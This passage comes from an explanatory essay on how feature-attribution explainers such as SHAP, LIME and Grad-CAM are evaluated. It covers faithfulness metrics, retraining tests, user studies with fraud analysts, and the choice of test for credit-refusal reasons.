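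comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without the words the explanation names. Under this sign convention, it also has low sufficiency, because the model keeps its confidence when it sees only those words. Suppose a model reads the review "A superb and moving film" and is 95 per cent confident that it is positive. The confidences in the table are invented.

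| Words named | Confidence without them | Comprehensiveness | Confidence with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| superb | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| superb, moving | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| all five words | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

An explanation that lists only "superb" scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. The model needs only one word of praise, so its confidence stays high when "superb" is removed and "moving" remains. A tester who used only sufficiency would not notice that the explanation had left out half the evidence, while one who used only comprehensiveness might conclude that "superb" hardly mattered.

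The explanation in the last row lists every word, so it explains nothing, yet it gets the best scores in the table. Neither measure detects this fault. A fair comparison has to allow every explainer the same number of words. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) averages over different numbers of words and, when it compares different types of explanation, adjusts the lists so that each removes the same number.

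That paper also defines the two measures differently. Its comprehensiveness is 1 if removing the named words changes the predicted label and 0 if it doesn't. Its sufficiency is 1 if the label stays the same when only the named words are kept, so a high score is good on both measures. Under these definitions, "film" would get a perfect sufficiency score, because a confidence of 0.52 still makes the review positive. A reader who sees a sufficiency of 0.9 in a paper has to look up the formula to know whether it is good or bad.

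Deletion and insertion curves don't require the tester to choose how many features to change. For deletion, the tester removes features one by one, starting with the highest attribution, and plots the output after each removal. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. Insertion starts from a baseline, such as a blurred photograph, and restores the features in the same order, so a faithful explanation should give a large area. Sarpong and Commey trace both curves to the paper that introduced RISE and list dependence on the baseline as the main weakness. Blacking out pixels and blurring them can give different curves for the same explanation.

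The curves depend only on the order of the features, so they cannot detect wrong amounts. They can also fail to distinguish explainers that disagree about the order. The lender's score drops to zero at the first deletion, whichever feature is deleted first, and stays at zero during insertion until both features are restored.

PGI, the prediction gap on important features, uses noise instead of removal. The tester adds small random amounts to the top-ranked features to produce an altered input x′, and averages the absolute change in the output:

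PGI = E| f(x) − f(x′) |

Its counterpart, PGU, adds the noise to the remaining features. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. Small noise keeps the altered applicant closer to a real one, although it can still produce impossible values such as 1.1 missed payments. It also means that the test measures the effect of changing a feature slightly instead of removing it. For the lender's applicant, noise of 0.1 on the missed payments changes the score by 0.3, while the same noise on the loan size changes it by 0.1. Ranking the missed payment first therefore gives a higher PGI, even though removing either feature has the same effect. The formula also uses the absolute change, so an explanation in which a high income raised the risk can score as well as one in which it lowered the risk.

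### Randomising the model's weights

Another kind of test alters the model instead of the input, to check whether the explainer uses the model at all. The tester replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once, and runs the explainer on the same input again. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned, so the attributions should change substantially. A variant compares the trained network's attributions with those from a second network trained on shuffled labels.

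No standard formula defines "substantially". In one worked example, Sarpong and Commey accept a cosine similarity below 0.1 between the old and new attributions, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions and 0 means no relation. They report that guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, fails the test with random weights. It can produce a convincing picture of what a network used even when the network has learned nothing.

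Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. An explainer that returned random numbers would pass them, because its output changes every time, but it would do badly on faithfulness correlation. Faithfulness correlation can in turn miss an explainer that highlights the outlines of objects without using the model, if the model happens to rely on outlines. Sarpong and Commey's table of published results also has gaps. It has entries for most gradient methods but none for LIME, Kernel SHAP or the version of SHAP for decision trees, which are the explainers a lender is most likely to use.

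### Strange inputs

The most serious objection to removal tests is that they can create inputs unlike the model's training data. For example, deleting "superb" and "moving" from "A superb and moving film" leaves "A and film". If the output changes, the removed words may have mattered, or the model may have failed because the input was unfamiliar.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) measured how large this effect can be in *F-Fidelity*. Their ResNet, a common type of image network, classified small photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection with 73 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 57 per cent when they set a random 5 per cent of the pixels to zero, and to 42 per cent when they set 10 per cent to zero. A copy of the network trained on such altered images still scored 73 per cent, so the missing pixels contained little information that the remaining ones lacked. The original network failed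 mostly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on. With a network like this, a test that removes pixels will make almost any list of them seem important.

ROAR ("remove and retrain") deals with this by training a new model. The tester removes the top-ranked features, say 10 per cent, from every input in the dataset, trains a new model on what remains, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. Because the new model was trained on inputs with missing features, a larger drop in accuracy should mean that the explainer found features that mattered. A companion test keeps only the top-ranked features and checks how well a model can still learn. Sarpong and Commey consider retraining one of the more defensible criteria, although the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments.

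However, retraining tests a different model from the one the explainer was applied to. Suppose a credit model relies on income and the explainer correctly reports this. After the tester removes income, a fresh model can recover it from the loan size and the loan-to-income ratio, so accuracy barely drops and the faithful explainer gets a poor score. Zheng and colleagues also point out, as earlier work had found, that the pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the answer. If an explainer marks exactly the pixels of a dog, a fresh model can learn to recognise the dog-shaped hole. ROAR also needs a new model for every explainer and every share of features removed.

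F-Fidelity keeps the idea of a model that is used to gaps but trains it only once. It has two stages:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random elements masked, up to a limit of 10 per cent by default. No explainer has any influence on which elements these are, so the pattern of gaps cannot reveal the answer.
2. For each explanation, remove a random half of the features it names, but never more than the limit from the first stage. Repeat this 50 times and record how much accuracy falls on average. Do the same for the features it does not name.

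Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and an explanation names 300 of them. Half of those would be 150, which is over the limit, so each trial removes 100. The altered image resembles those the copy was trained on.

To find out whether the result was better than existing tests, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations of known quality. They made these by replacing more and more of an established explainer's output with noise, from none to all. A sound test should rank these versions by how much noise they contain. When the tester removes the important features, the score should fall as the noise increases, giving a rank correlation of −1. The table shows the correlations for ResNets on photographs and for a smaller recurrent network on film reviews. "Partial removal" is an earlier method that removes a random part of the named features without fine-tuning the model. Grad-CAM draws a coarse heat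 map from the inner layers of an image network, and LayerCAM is a variant of it.

| Data and starting explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
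| Film reviews, Integrated Gradients | −1.00 | not tested | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The positive numbers are alarming because they mean that noisier explanations tended to score higher, as happened for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100 under both plain removal and ROAR. Plain removal probably favored noise because Grad-CAM marks compact regions, while noise scatters the marked pixels, and scattered holes disrupt the network more. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's poor results to leaked information and to retraining that may not have converged. F-Fidelity did better but did not fully fix the test, since its result for LayerCAM, −0.26, is weak. Partial removal alone accounts for much of the improvement, and in three of the five rows the fine-tuning adds nothing.

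On the photographs, the problem arose only when the tester removed important features. When the tester removed unimportant ones instead, all four methods ranked the noisy explanations almost perfectly. Sufficiency-style tests may therefore be safer than comprehensiveness-style tests on images. This did not hold for sensor readings from a boiler, where the correlation should have been +1 but was 0.22 for plain removal and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

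F-Fidelity had almost no advantage on text. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models tolerate missing words and recommend the simpler tests for them. This conclusion calls for some caution, because in their own results a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, lost more than 7 points of accuracy when a tenth of the words were missing. The recurrent network lost less than 3. They also advise masking some random features before using a removal test to see how far the model's accuracy falls, which is sound in either case. If accuracy falls sharply, the test will mostly measure how strange the inputs are.

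Two doubts about F-Fidelity remain. First, the fine-tuned copy is not the model that the lender uses. Fine-tuning lowered another type of network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs from 50.3 to 46.9 per cent, and heavier masking made the copy's predictions differ more from the original's. Second, the validation is narrow, because a test that can rank an explanation above noisier versions of itself may still fail to rank SHAP against LIME, which is the choice a practitioner faces.

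F-Fidelity can also help decide how many features an explanation should include. Zheng and colleagues prove this for an idealised case, in which features fall into tiers of equal influence and the explainer ranks them as exact Shapley values would. In that case, the score rises as the list of included features grows to the size of the top tier, and falls once the list is long enough. The turning point is an estimate of how many features matter most.

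Another remedy is to replace the removed features with realistic values from a generative model, so that an applicant whose income was removed gets one that fits the rest of the file. Sarpong and Commey regard constraining inputs like this as the principled solution, but it adds a second model to validate.

### Running several tests together

Quantus, an open-source library, is the main tool for running many tests. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, count 27 metrics in it, including nine for faithfulness and four for robustness. Its *User guidelines* tell users not to "throw" a few metrics at an explanation and consider the job done, and state that "a single metric never suffices as a sole criterion" for the quality of an explainer. DeYoung and colleagues similarly described their leaderboard as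 a "results board" that does not privilege any metric.

The most useful advice in the guidelines is to include a random explanation as a control. If random numbers score about as well as SHAP, the test is not measuring faithfulness in that setting. This check doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. It is necessary because Zheng and colleagues found that plain removal sometimes rated random explainers above ones that matched the known answer.

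The guidelines also list settings that can change a result significantly, including the type of perturbation, how the attributions are normalised, and whether the test uses their signs. Many papers omit such details, so the library's version of a metric may differ from the original. If a lender reports "faithfulness correlation 0.7" without these settings, readers don't have enough information to check the figure.

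OpenXAI takes a more standardised approach, packaging datasets, trained models, explainers and metrics with public leaderboards so that researchers can compare a new explainer with existing ones under the same conditions. Its faithfulness metrics include PGI and PGU. For logistic regression models, it also compares attributions with the model's coefficients, a practice Rawal and colleagues object to. The leaderboards help someone developing an explainer more than someone choosing one, because the better explainer can change with the model, as it can with astuteness.

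Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey proposes a ten-item reporting checklist based on the idea of a test suite, though the checklist is not an agreed standard. Seven items cover the details behind the attribution, such as the model's output, the baseline and the number of samples. The eighth is at least one randomisation check, and the ninth is at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric. The last covers which known failures might apply.

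One of their two examples reports an infidelity of 0.012 for SHAP on a model that predicts the probability of default, but this number means little on its own. The square root of 0.012 is 0.11, so the explanation's predictions are typically off by 11 percentage points. An attribution of zero for every feature predicts no change, so its infidelity is the mean squared change in the output. If the noise in this test typically moved the output by 11 points, SHAP did no better than a list of zeros. The example gives no control, so readers cannot tell whether SHAP did better than that. It also leaves out the stability metric that the ninth item requires.

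In a May 2026 study, Pereira and colleagues ran five Quantus metrics on 32 tabular datasets. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation (occlusion applied to table columns) on three types of model. Their "faithfulness estimate" measures how well the attributions correlate with the changes in output when features are changed. "Selectivity" is a deletion test. The table shows the range of mean scores across ten bands of model performance, for inputs that all three models classified correctly.

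| Explainer | Faithfulness estimate (high is good) | Selectivity (low is good) | Average sensitivity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Pereira and colleagues call LIME the most robust of the three methods, but also unreliable with the settings they used. Their robustness claim depends on the worst case, measured by maximum sensitivity, where LIME was best in all ten bands. On average sensitivity, Feature Ablation beat LIME in five of the ten. These figures may be unreliable, because in three bands LIME's mean worst-case change is smaller than its mean average change, which is impossible over the same perturbations. LIME's low faithfulness may come from its settings. Pereira and colleagues suspect the width of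 the neighbourhood around each input, but they tried only one width.

The study's results are still a good reason to run more than one test. A practitioner who looked only at worst-case stability would choose LIME, whose attributions had little relation to the model's behaviour. One who looked only at the faithfulness estimate would choose Feature Ablation, but Pereira and colleagues warn that its near-perfect scores probably arise because the explainer and the test alter the input in similar ways. They recommend selectivity as a fairer comparison. The three explainers score almost the same on selectivity, either because they order the features equally well or because the test is not sensitive enough to separate them. Including a random explanation would have helped to settle this, but the study did not do so.

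## The case for testing usefulness in the task

An explanation's robustness and faithfulness can be computed without anyone using it. But organisations use explainers to make better decisions, debug faster or audit more reliably. An explanation can be stable and faithful and still not help, for example because it contains only what a fraud analyst has already noticed. Testing usefulness means giving explanations to the people who will use them and measuring how well those people do their work. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, warn that without such a test, an organisation could choose an explainer that makes its decisions worse.

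### Real tasks, simple tasks and no people

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim divided evaluations of explanations into three levels. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), the review behind DFKI's catalogue of metrics, calls this one of the field's most common schemes. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real task, as when loan officers decide on real applications. A human-grounded evaluation gives people, often recruited online, a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output. A functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula and no people, so all the robustness scores and faithfulness tests above belong to this level.

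More realistic evaluations take more resources. A less realistic one is good enough if it leads to the same choice of explainer, but it may not, even when it involves people. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which how well people predicted a model's output using explanations did not show how much the explanations helped them with a real decision.

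Even a realistic task can't show whether an explanation helps without the right comparison. In a 2018 study, five anaesthetists were better at judging the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery when they had a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than when they had neither. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the study had no condition with the model's prediction alone. The prediction could therefore account for the whole improvement.

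### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Jesus and colleagues included that comparison. They worked with an online retailer whose model scores every payment for fraud risk. If the score falls in an uncertain middle band, a human analyst accepts or declines the payment. Three professional analysts who already used the system reviewed 1,300 past payments from this band. By then, the retailer knew whether each payment was fraudulent.

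In the first stage, the analysts saw only the details of each payment. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation of that score. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP (in its version for decision trees) or TreeInterpreter, another method for tree-based models. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. All three methods used the same format, so layout could not give one an advantage. Half the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

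| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy (%) | Frauds caught (%) | Legitimate payments declined (%) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0 | 35.9 | 15.7 | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0 | 25.0 | 19.6 | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6 | 27.0 | 10.1 | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5 | 25.6 | 12.7 | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 | 45.7 |

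With the score, the analysts worked a quarter faster, but their accuracy fell to barely above chance. Adding explanations raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points over the score alone, a gain that was not statistically significant. The analysts were still less accurate than when they had only the payment details.

The ranking of the explainers depends on the outcome chosen. SHAP comes first on accuracy and TreeInterpreter on speed. LIME comes first on consistency, because the analysts agreed with one another most often when they saw its explanations. However, they liked LIME least and rated it lowest for helping them decide quickly, and it was in fact the slowest of the three.

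Only the differences in time between explainers were statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had chosen a sample large enough to detect a 15-point difference in accuracy, but the largest gap between two explainers was 3.2 points. Detecting a gap that small with the same error rates would require about 4,000 payments per explainer, by a standard calculation. At 45 seconds per payment, an analyst would need about 50 hours for each explainer.

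LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5 per cent of their listed features, yet the analysts' accuracy differed by only 2 points between the two methods. Perhaps the analysts paid little attention to which features an explanation listed. Testing this would require showing them explanations that list the wrong features.

### The stricter repeat

Amarasinghe and colleagues tested the usefulness of explanations in the task in a second experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts. They added two placebo conditions, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. Each of the seven conditions had 500 payments. Overall, 15 per cent of payments were fraudulent, matching the true rate in the uncertain band. Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work.

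They also replaced accuracy as the main outcome, because it counts a $5 mistake and a $5,000 mistake the same. Accuracy can also mislead when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every payment would have been 85 per cent accurate, better than the real analysts in any condition.

The new measure, per cent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Approving a legitimate $100 order counts as $400, because the customer is expected to spend another $300 in future. Declining that order loses $80, made up of $50 for the even chance that the customer does not pay another way and $30 for the one-in-ten chance of losing the future business. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300. Amarasinghe and colleagues settled these weights after the experiment, using the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts.

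| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret (%) | Accuracy (%) | Average time (s) | Passed to a senior analyst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 5.9 |
| Details and score | 8.9 | 82.2 | 51.3 | 2.2 |
| With SHAP | 9.7 | 81.9 | 67.3 | 3.2 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 2.8 |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 83.2 | 57.7 | 2.6 |
| With random features | 9.0 | 82.7 | 56.3 | 1.2 |
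| With irrelevant features | 9.7 | 81.2 | 62.2 | 1.6 |

In the second study, no explainer significantly improved regret or accuracy over the model's score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by 16 and 14 seconds per payment. Random features did about as well as real explanations. However, the first study had found little benefit to begin with. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe its gain in accuracy as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not.

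LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, so how well it ranks depends on which outcome is measured. The analysts also felt most confident with LIME, and were sure of their decision 36 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent with the score alone. They gave the placebo explanations low ratings, but decided about as well with them as with the real ones.

The slowdown may be smaller in practice. At least one analyst checked the explanations against the payment details, and might not do so on a busy day. Amarasinghe and colleagues also added ten minutes for every payment passed to a senior analyst. If the averages in the table include this penalty, it accounts for 6 of SHAP's 16 extra seconds, although the difference in how often analysts passed payments on could be due to chance.

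The experiment also does not show that explanations are useless for catching fraud. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments. Even the drop in the share caught, from 49 per cent with the score alone to 38 per cent with SHAP, was not significant, so the study could have missed a worthwhile improvement too. The conditions ran in a fixed order, with SHAP the first of the explainers and the placebos last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the placebos. They also received no feedback that might have taught them to use the explanations better. The study used only payments for which the model's prediction was uncertain, and a list of the factors behind a prediction may be least informative in those cases.

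### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

Experiments like these would be unnecessary if an easily computed score predicted their results. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) looked for such a score with 320 lay users. Each user saw photographs with a network's label and its confidence, and decided whether each label was right. Some also saw a heat map from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the region that most supports the label. As a control, others saw a map that marked the most conspicuous object without using the network. A final group saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

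On everyday objects, users were right 72.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 72.6 with Grad-CAM, 73.9 with Extremal Perturbation, 72.1 with the control map and 76.1 with the similar photographs. The differences among the three kinds of map were not significant. On dog breeds, which most people find hard to tell apart, accuracy fell from 61.7 per cent without an explanation to 56.7 with Extremal Perturbation and 57.2 with the similar photographs.

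Nguyen and colleagues compared users' accuracy with three automatic scores, each of which measures how well a heat map matches a box that people drew around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday objects, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

The correlations are poor support for the scores, but these scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The correlations may also be too low, because the accuracy for a given image and explanation could depend on as few as two people's answers, and the noise from so few answers pulls a correlation towards zero.

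Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested a faithfulness score. They recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, analysed about 240 in each of three scenarios. Participants studied images together with a network's answers and, in most conditions, heat maps. They then predicted the network's answers for new images without seeing any maps. Hiding the maps matters because people can otherwise work out the answer from them without learning how the network works. Each participant did this three times, with five images to study and seven to predict.

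The usefulness score is the participants' accuracy after studying with an explainer's maps divided by their accuracy after studying without maps, combined over the three rounds. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. In the first scenario, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow, and participants had to discover this. In the second, it told two plant families apart by leaf features that untrained people would not notice. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

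| Explainer | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Control map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first scenario is good evidence that explanations can help with debugging. By the last round, participants who studied Grad-CAM's maps correctly predicted the network's answers 84 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for those who saw no maps. But the best explainer changed with the task. The plain gradient tied for last on huskies and wolves but tied for first on leaves, and no explainer helped with foxes.

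Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with a deletion test, which predicted usefulness poorly. The relation may even have been inverse, since some of the least useful explainers had some of the best deletion scores. But each scenario had only six explainers, so a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and the study could easily have missed a moderate positive relation. The deletion test itself may also be flawed. Zheng and colleagues found that plain removal sometimes gives noisier explanations higher scores, and a test with that flaw could fail to predict usefulness even if faithfulness matters a great deal.

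Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a heat map shows which part of an image the network used but not what it detected there. Knowing that a network used the background is enough to understand how it separates huskies from wolves, but knowing that it used a fox's ears doesn't help much if the ears of both species look alike. In their data, maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked similar. Much of this pattern comes from the difference between the fox scenario and the other two, so it needs testing on more tasks.

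In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap in text. They studied ten question-answering systems from a public leaderboard. Each system supports its answer with sentences from Wikipedia, and the leaderboard scores these by their overlap with sentences that annotators chose. The scores correlated poorly with crowdworkers' ratings.

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) presents REX, a system that withholds a prediction if its explanation is likely to be poor. REX learns to recognise poor explanations from the attributions, their faithfulness and stability scores, and examples that people have labelled good or bad. The human test used explanations of a football model's estimates of the chance that a shot would become a goal. Five people rated each of 1,050 explanations, and the analysis included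 149 of the 175 participants.

REX had a 0.64 probability of ranking a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, where chance is 0.5. An adapted version of an earlier metric trained on human preferences scored 0.53, and the model's confidence in its prediction scored 0.46. Even REX's score is modest for a system that had learned from human ratings and could also use two automatic scores.

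Stradiotti and colleagues also tried rejecting explanations on one score alone, using five other datasets. On sleep recordings, faithfulness alone reached 0.67 and stability alone 0.57, compared with 0.77 for REX. These figures probably overstate how well the automatic scores work, because the same scores helped define which explanations counted as good. A good explanation had to avoid the bottom tenth on both faithfulness and stability and also pass a simulated human judgement.

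### Cost and persuasion

The main objection to usefulness tests is practical. Simple tasks are cheap to test. Colin and colleagues put the cost at $50 per explainer and scenario. But real tasks need experts, who are scarce. The three fraud analysts were the only people the retailer had for this work, and even 500 payments per condition left the results very uncertain. A developer who changes explainers or settings every week cannot run such an experiment each time.

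The results also apply to only one task, as the table of heat maps shows. Supporters of usefulness testing can reply that this reflects how explanations work and isn't a defect of the test. If the best explainer for huskies and wolves is not the best for leaves, a score that gives one ranking for every purpose must be wrong for some.

Outcomes can't always be measured. The retailer eventually learned which payments were fraudulent, but a lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The lender can time its loan officers and check whether they agree with one another, but it can't count all their mistakes.

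A more fundamental worry is that people may prefer a persuasive explanation to a faithful one. Dembinsky and colleagues note that people trust predictions more readily when they come with an explanation, often without examining it. If an explanation looks strange, a person also cannot tell whether the explainer or the model is wrong. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment whose participants preferred one decision aid but performed significantly better with the other. The fraud analysts likewise felt more confident with explanations that did not improve their decisions.

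These findings count against judging an explanation by what people think of it. Jesus and colleagues collect users' ratings but also measure accuracy and decision time. Amarasinghe and colleagues go further and argue for testing people's decisions instead of asking how much they like or trust an explanation. In such a test, an explanation that people like scores no better unless it improves their decisions.

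However, a persuasive explanation can improve decisions without being faithful. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time and its users, on their own, 80 per cent. Even an invented explanation can raise the users' accuracy by persuading them to accept the model's answer more often. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of text tasks in which explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right. In their own experiment, users who judged dog photographs altered to fool the network tended to accept its wrong labels more often when they saw an explanation.

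A tester can catch this by including enough cases in which the model is wrong and reporting those results separately. Colin and colleagues made half of the network's answers wrong in two of their three scenarios, so participants could not do well by assuming the network was right. Testers can also use placebo explanations. If an invented explanation works as well as a real one, the benefit does not come from information about the model.

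A usefulness test that finds no benefit doesn't show why. SHAP may have misdescribed the fraud model, in which case the retailer needs a better explainer. Or SHAP may have described the model correctly but given the analysts no new information, which is close to what Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect. In that case, a more faithful explainer would not help. The retailer would need a faithfulness test to tell which happened.

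## The case for fixing the purpose before the test

A retailer or lender can choose from many tests of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right one depends on what people will use the explanation for. On this view, someone has to decide what the explanations are meant to tell the reader before asking which explainer scores best. For example, a list of reasons for refusing a loan could mean that the lender would have approved the applicant without these problems, or that these problems alone were enough for a refusal. Either claim can be true while the other is false, so the lender has to know which one it is making before it can check it.

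Researchers rarely settle the purpose of an explanation before testing it. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 56 per cent of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11 per cent formally defined any objective for explanations. The team checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22. The percentages are therefore rough, but errors at that rate would not close the 45-point gap.

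### Three choices in a faithfulness test

Shanklin and colleagues show that designing a test that alters the input involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one score. They rewrote eight published tests in this form and proved that each rewritten test ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The table shows the choices made in three of these tests.

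| Test | Comparison inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input after random changes of a chosen kind | The output moves by the amount the attributions predict | Average over the changes |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | The model's confidence falls | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | The named features alone | The model's confidence stays high | Single comparison |

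Every test except faithfulness correlation averages its comparisons or makes only one. None of the eight tests uses the worst result, although a lender that feared a single serious error in a notice might prefer that.

Shanklin and colleagues use a small example to prove that these choices can reverse a ranking. A model gives a four-feature input a score of 20. Replacing only one feature at a time with its baseline lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity here uses only those single replacements, while the other two tests use each attribution's top two features.

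| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

B ranks above C on sufficiency, because the model keeps 7 of its original score of 20 with only B's pair (features 2 and 3) and 6 with only C's pair (features 3 and 4). C ranks above B on comprehensiveness, because the score falls to 1 without C's pair but only to 5 without B's. Attribution A ranks last on both tests, even though it perfectly predicts the effect of replacing any single feature.

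The three tests rank different attributions first because the features interact. Feature 1 adds 12 points when the other three are present, yet features 1 and 2 on their own score only 1. If the features' effects added up, an attribution that gave each feature its own effect would come first on all three tests. Shanklin and colleagues constructed the example to show that a conflict is possible, so it doesn't show how often one occurs in practice.

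### One requirement or several

Shanklin and colleagues see faithfulness as a single requirement, accuracy about the model's behaviour, that is incomplete until someone specifies what an explanation should be accurate about. They favour this account of why tests disagree over two others. One is that people have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do about fairness. The other is that the tests are imperfect measures of one quantity, in which case better measurement would make their results agree.

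Their framework supports this less than they suggest. They infer that the tests share a standard of accuracy because each one evaluates explanations using the model's outputs for the original input and the comparison inputs. But they included only tests that work this way, and left out tests that alter the model, such as ROAR. The shared standard therefore comes largely from their choice of which tests to reconstruct.

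Shanklin and colleagues' conditions also do not ensure that a test measures accuracy. Suppose a test gave an explanation a high score whenever removing the features it names left the output unchanged. The test would meet every condition, but it would favour explanations that name irrelevant features. The eight tests share a sensible aim because Shanklin and colleagues chose tests that share it.

They also argue that the tests cannot be noisy measures of one quantity, because the framework reproduces each test exactly and the results are different quantities. That doesn't follow, because two mathematics exams with different questions also produce different quantities, and both may still measure the same ability.

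Their other argument is stronger because it does not depend on the framework. Only a definite statement can be checked for accuracy, and an attribution or a list of words is not one. In the earlier film review, for example, the word "superb" was enough for a confident prediction, but the model did not need it. Better measurement could not make the sufficiency and comprehensiveness results agree here, because both are correct and the two tests measure different things.

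This argument still leaves room for rival concepts of faithfulness. Some researchers want an explanation to describe how the model arrived at its output. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes faithful interpretations as those that accurately reflect the model's reasoning process, and Subhash and colleagues also define faithfulness by the model's decision-making process. Two credit models could return the same score for every possible application even though one never uses age and the other adds a penalty for age in one part of the network and cancels it exactly in another. Because their outputs are identical, any test in Shanklin and colleagues' framework would give the same explanation the same score for both models. Someone interested in the process could say that an explanation that omits age is faithful only to the first model.

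Shanklin and colleagues mention an account of this kind and claim their conclusion only for the tests and explanations they studied. Their advice holds for those cases. A practitioner choosing between comprehensiveness and sufficiency should ask what the explanation is for. A practitioner choosing between one of these tests and an inspection of the model's internals must also decide what they mean by faithfulness.

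### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues try out their approach on the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. The duty to give principal reasons dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. Under the official interpretation they quote, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use any particular method to select the reasons. The word "considered" might even cover age in the second model above, which uses age and then cancels its effect. Comparing outputs would not reveal that use.

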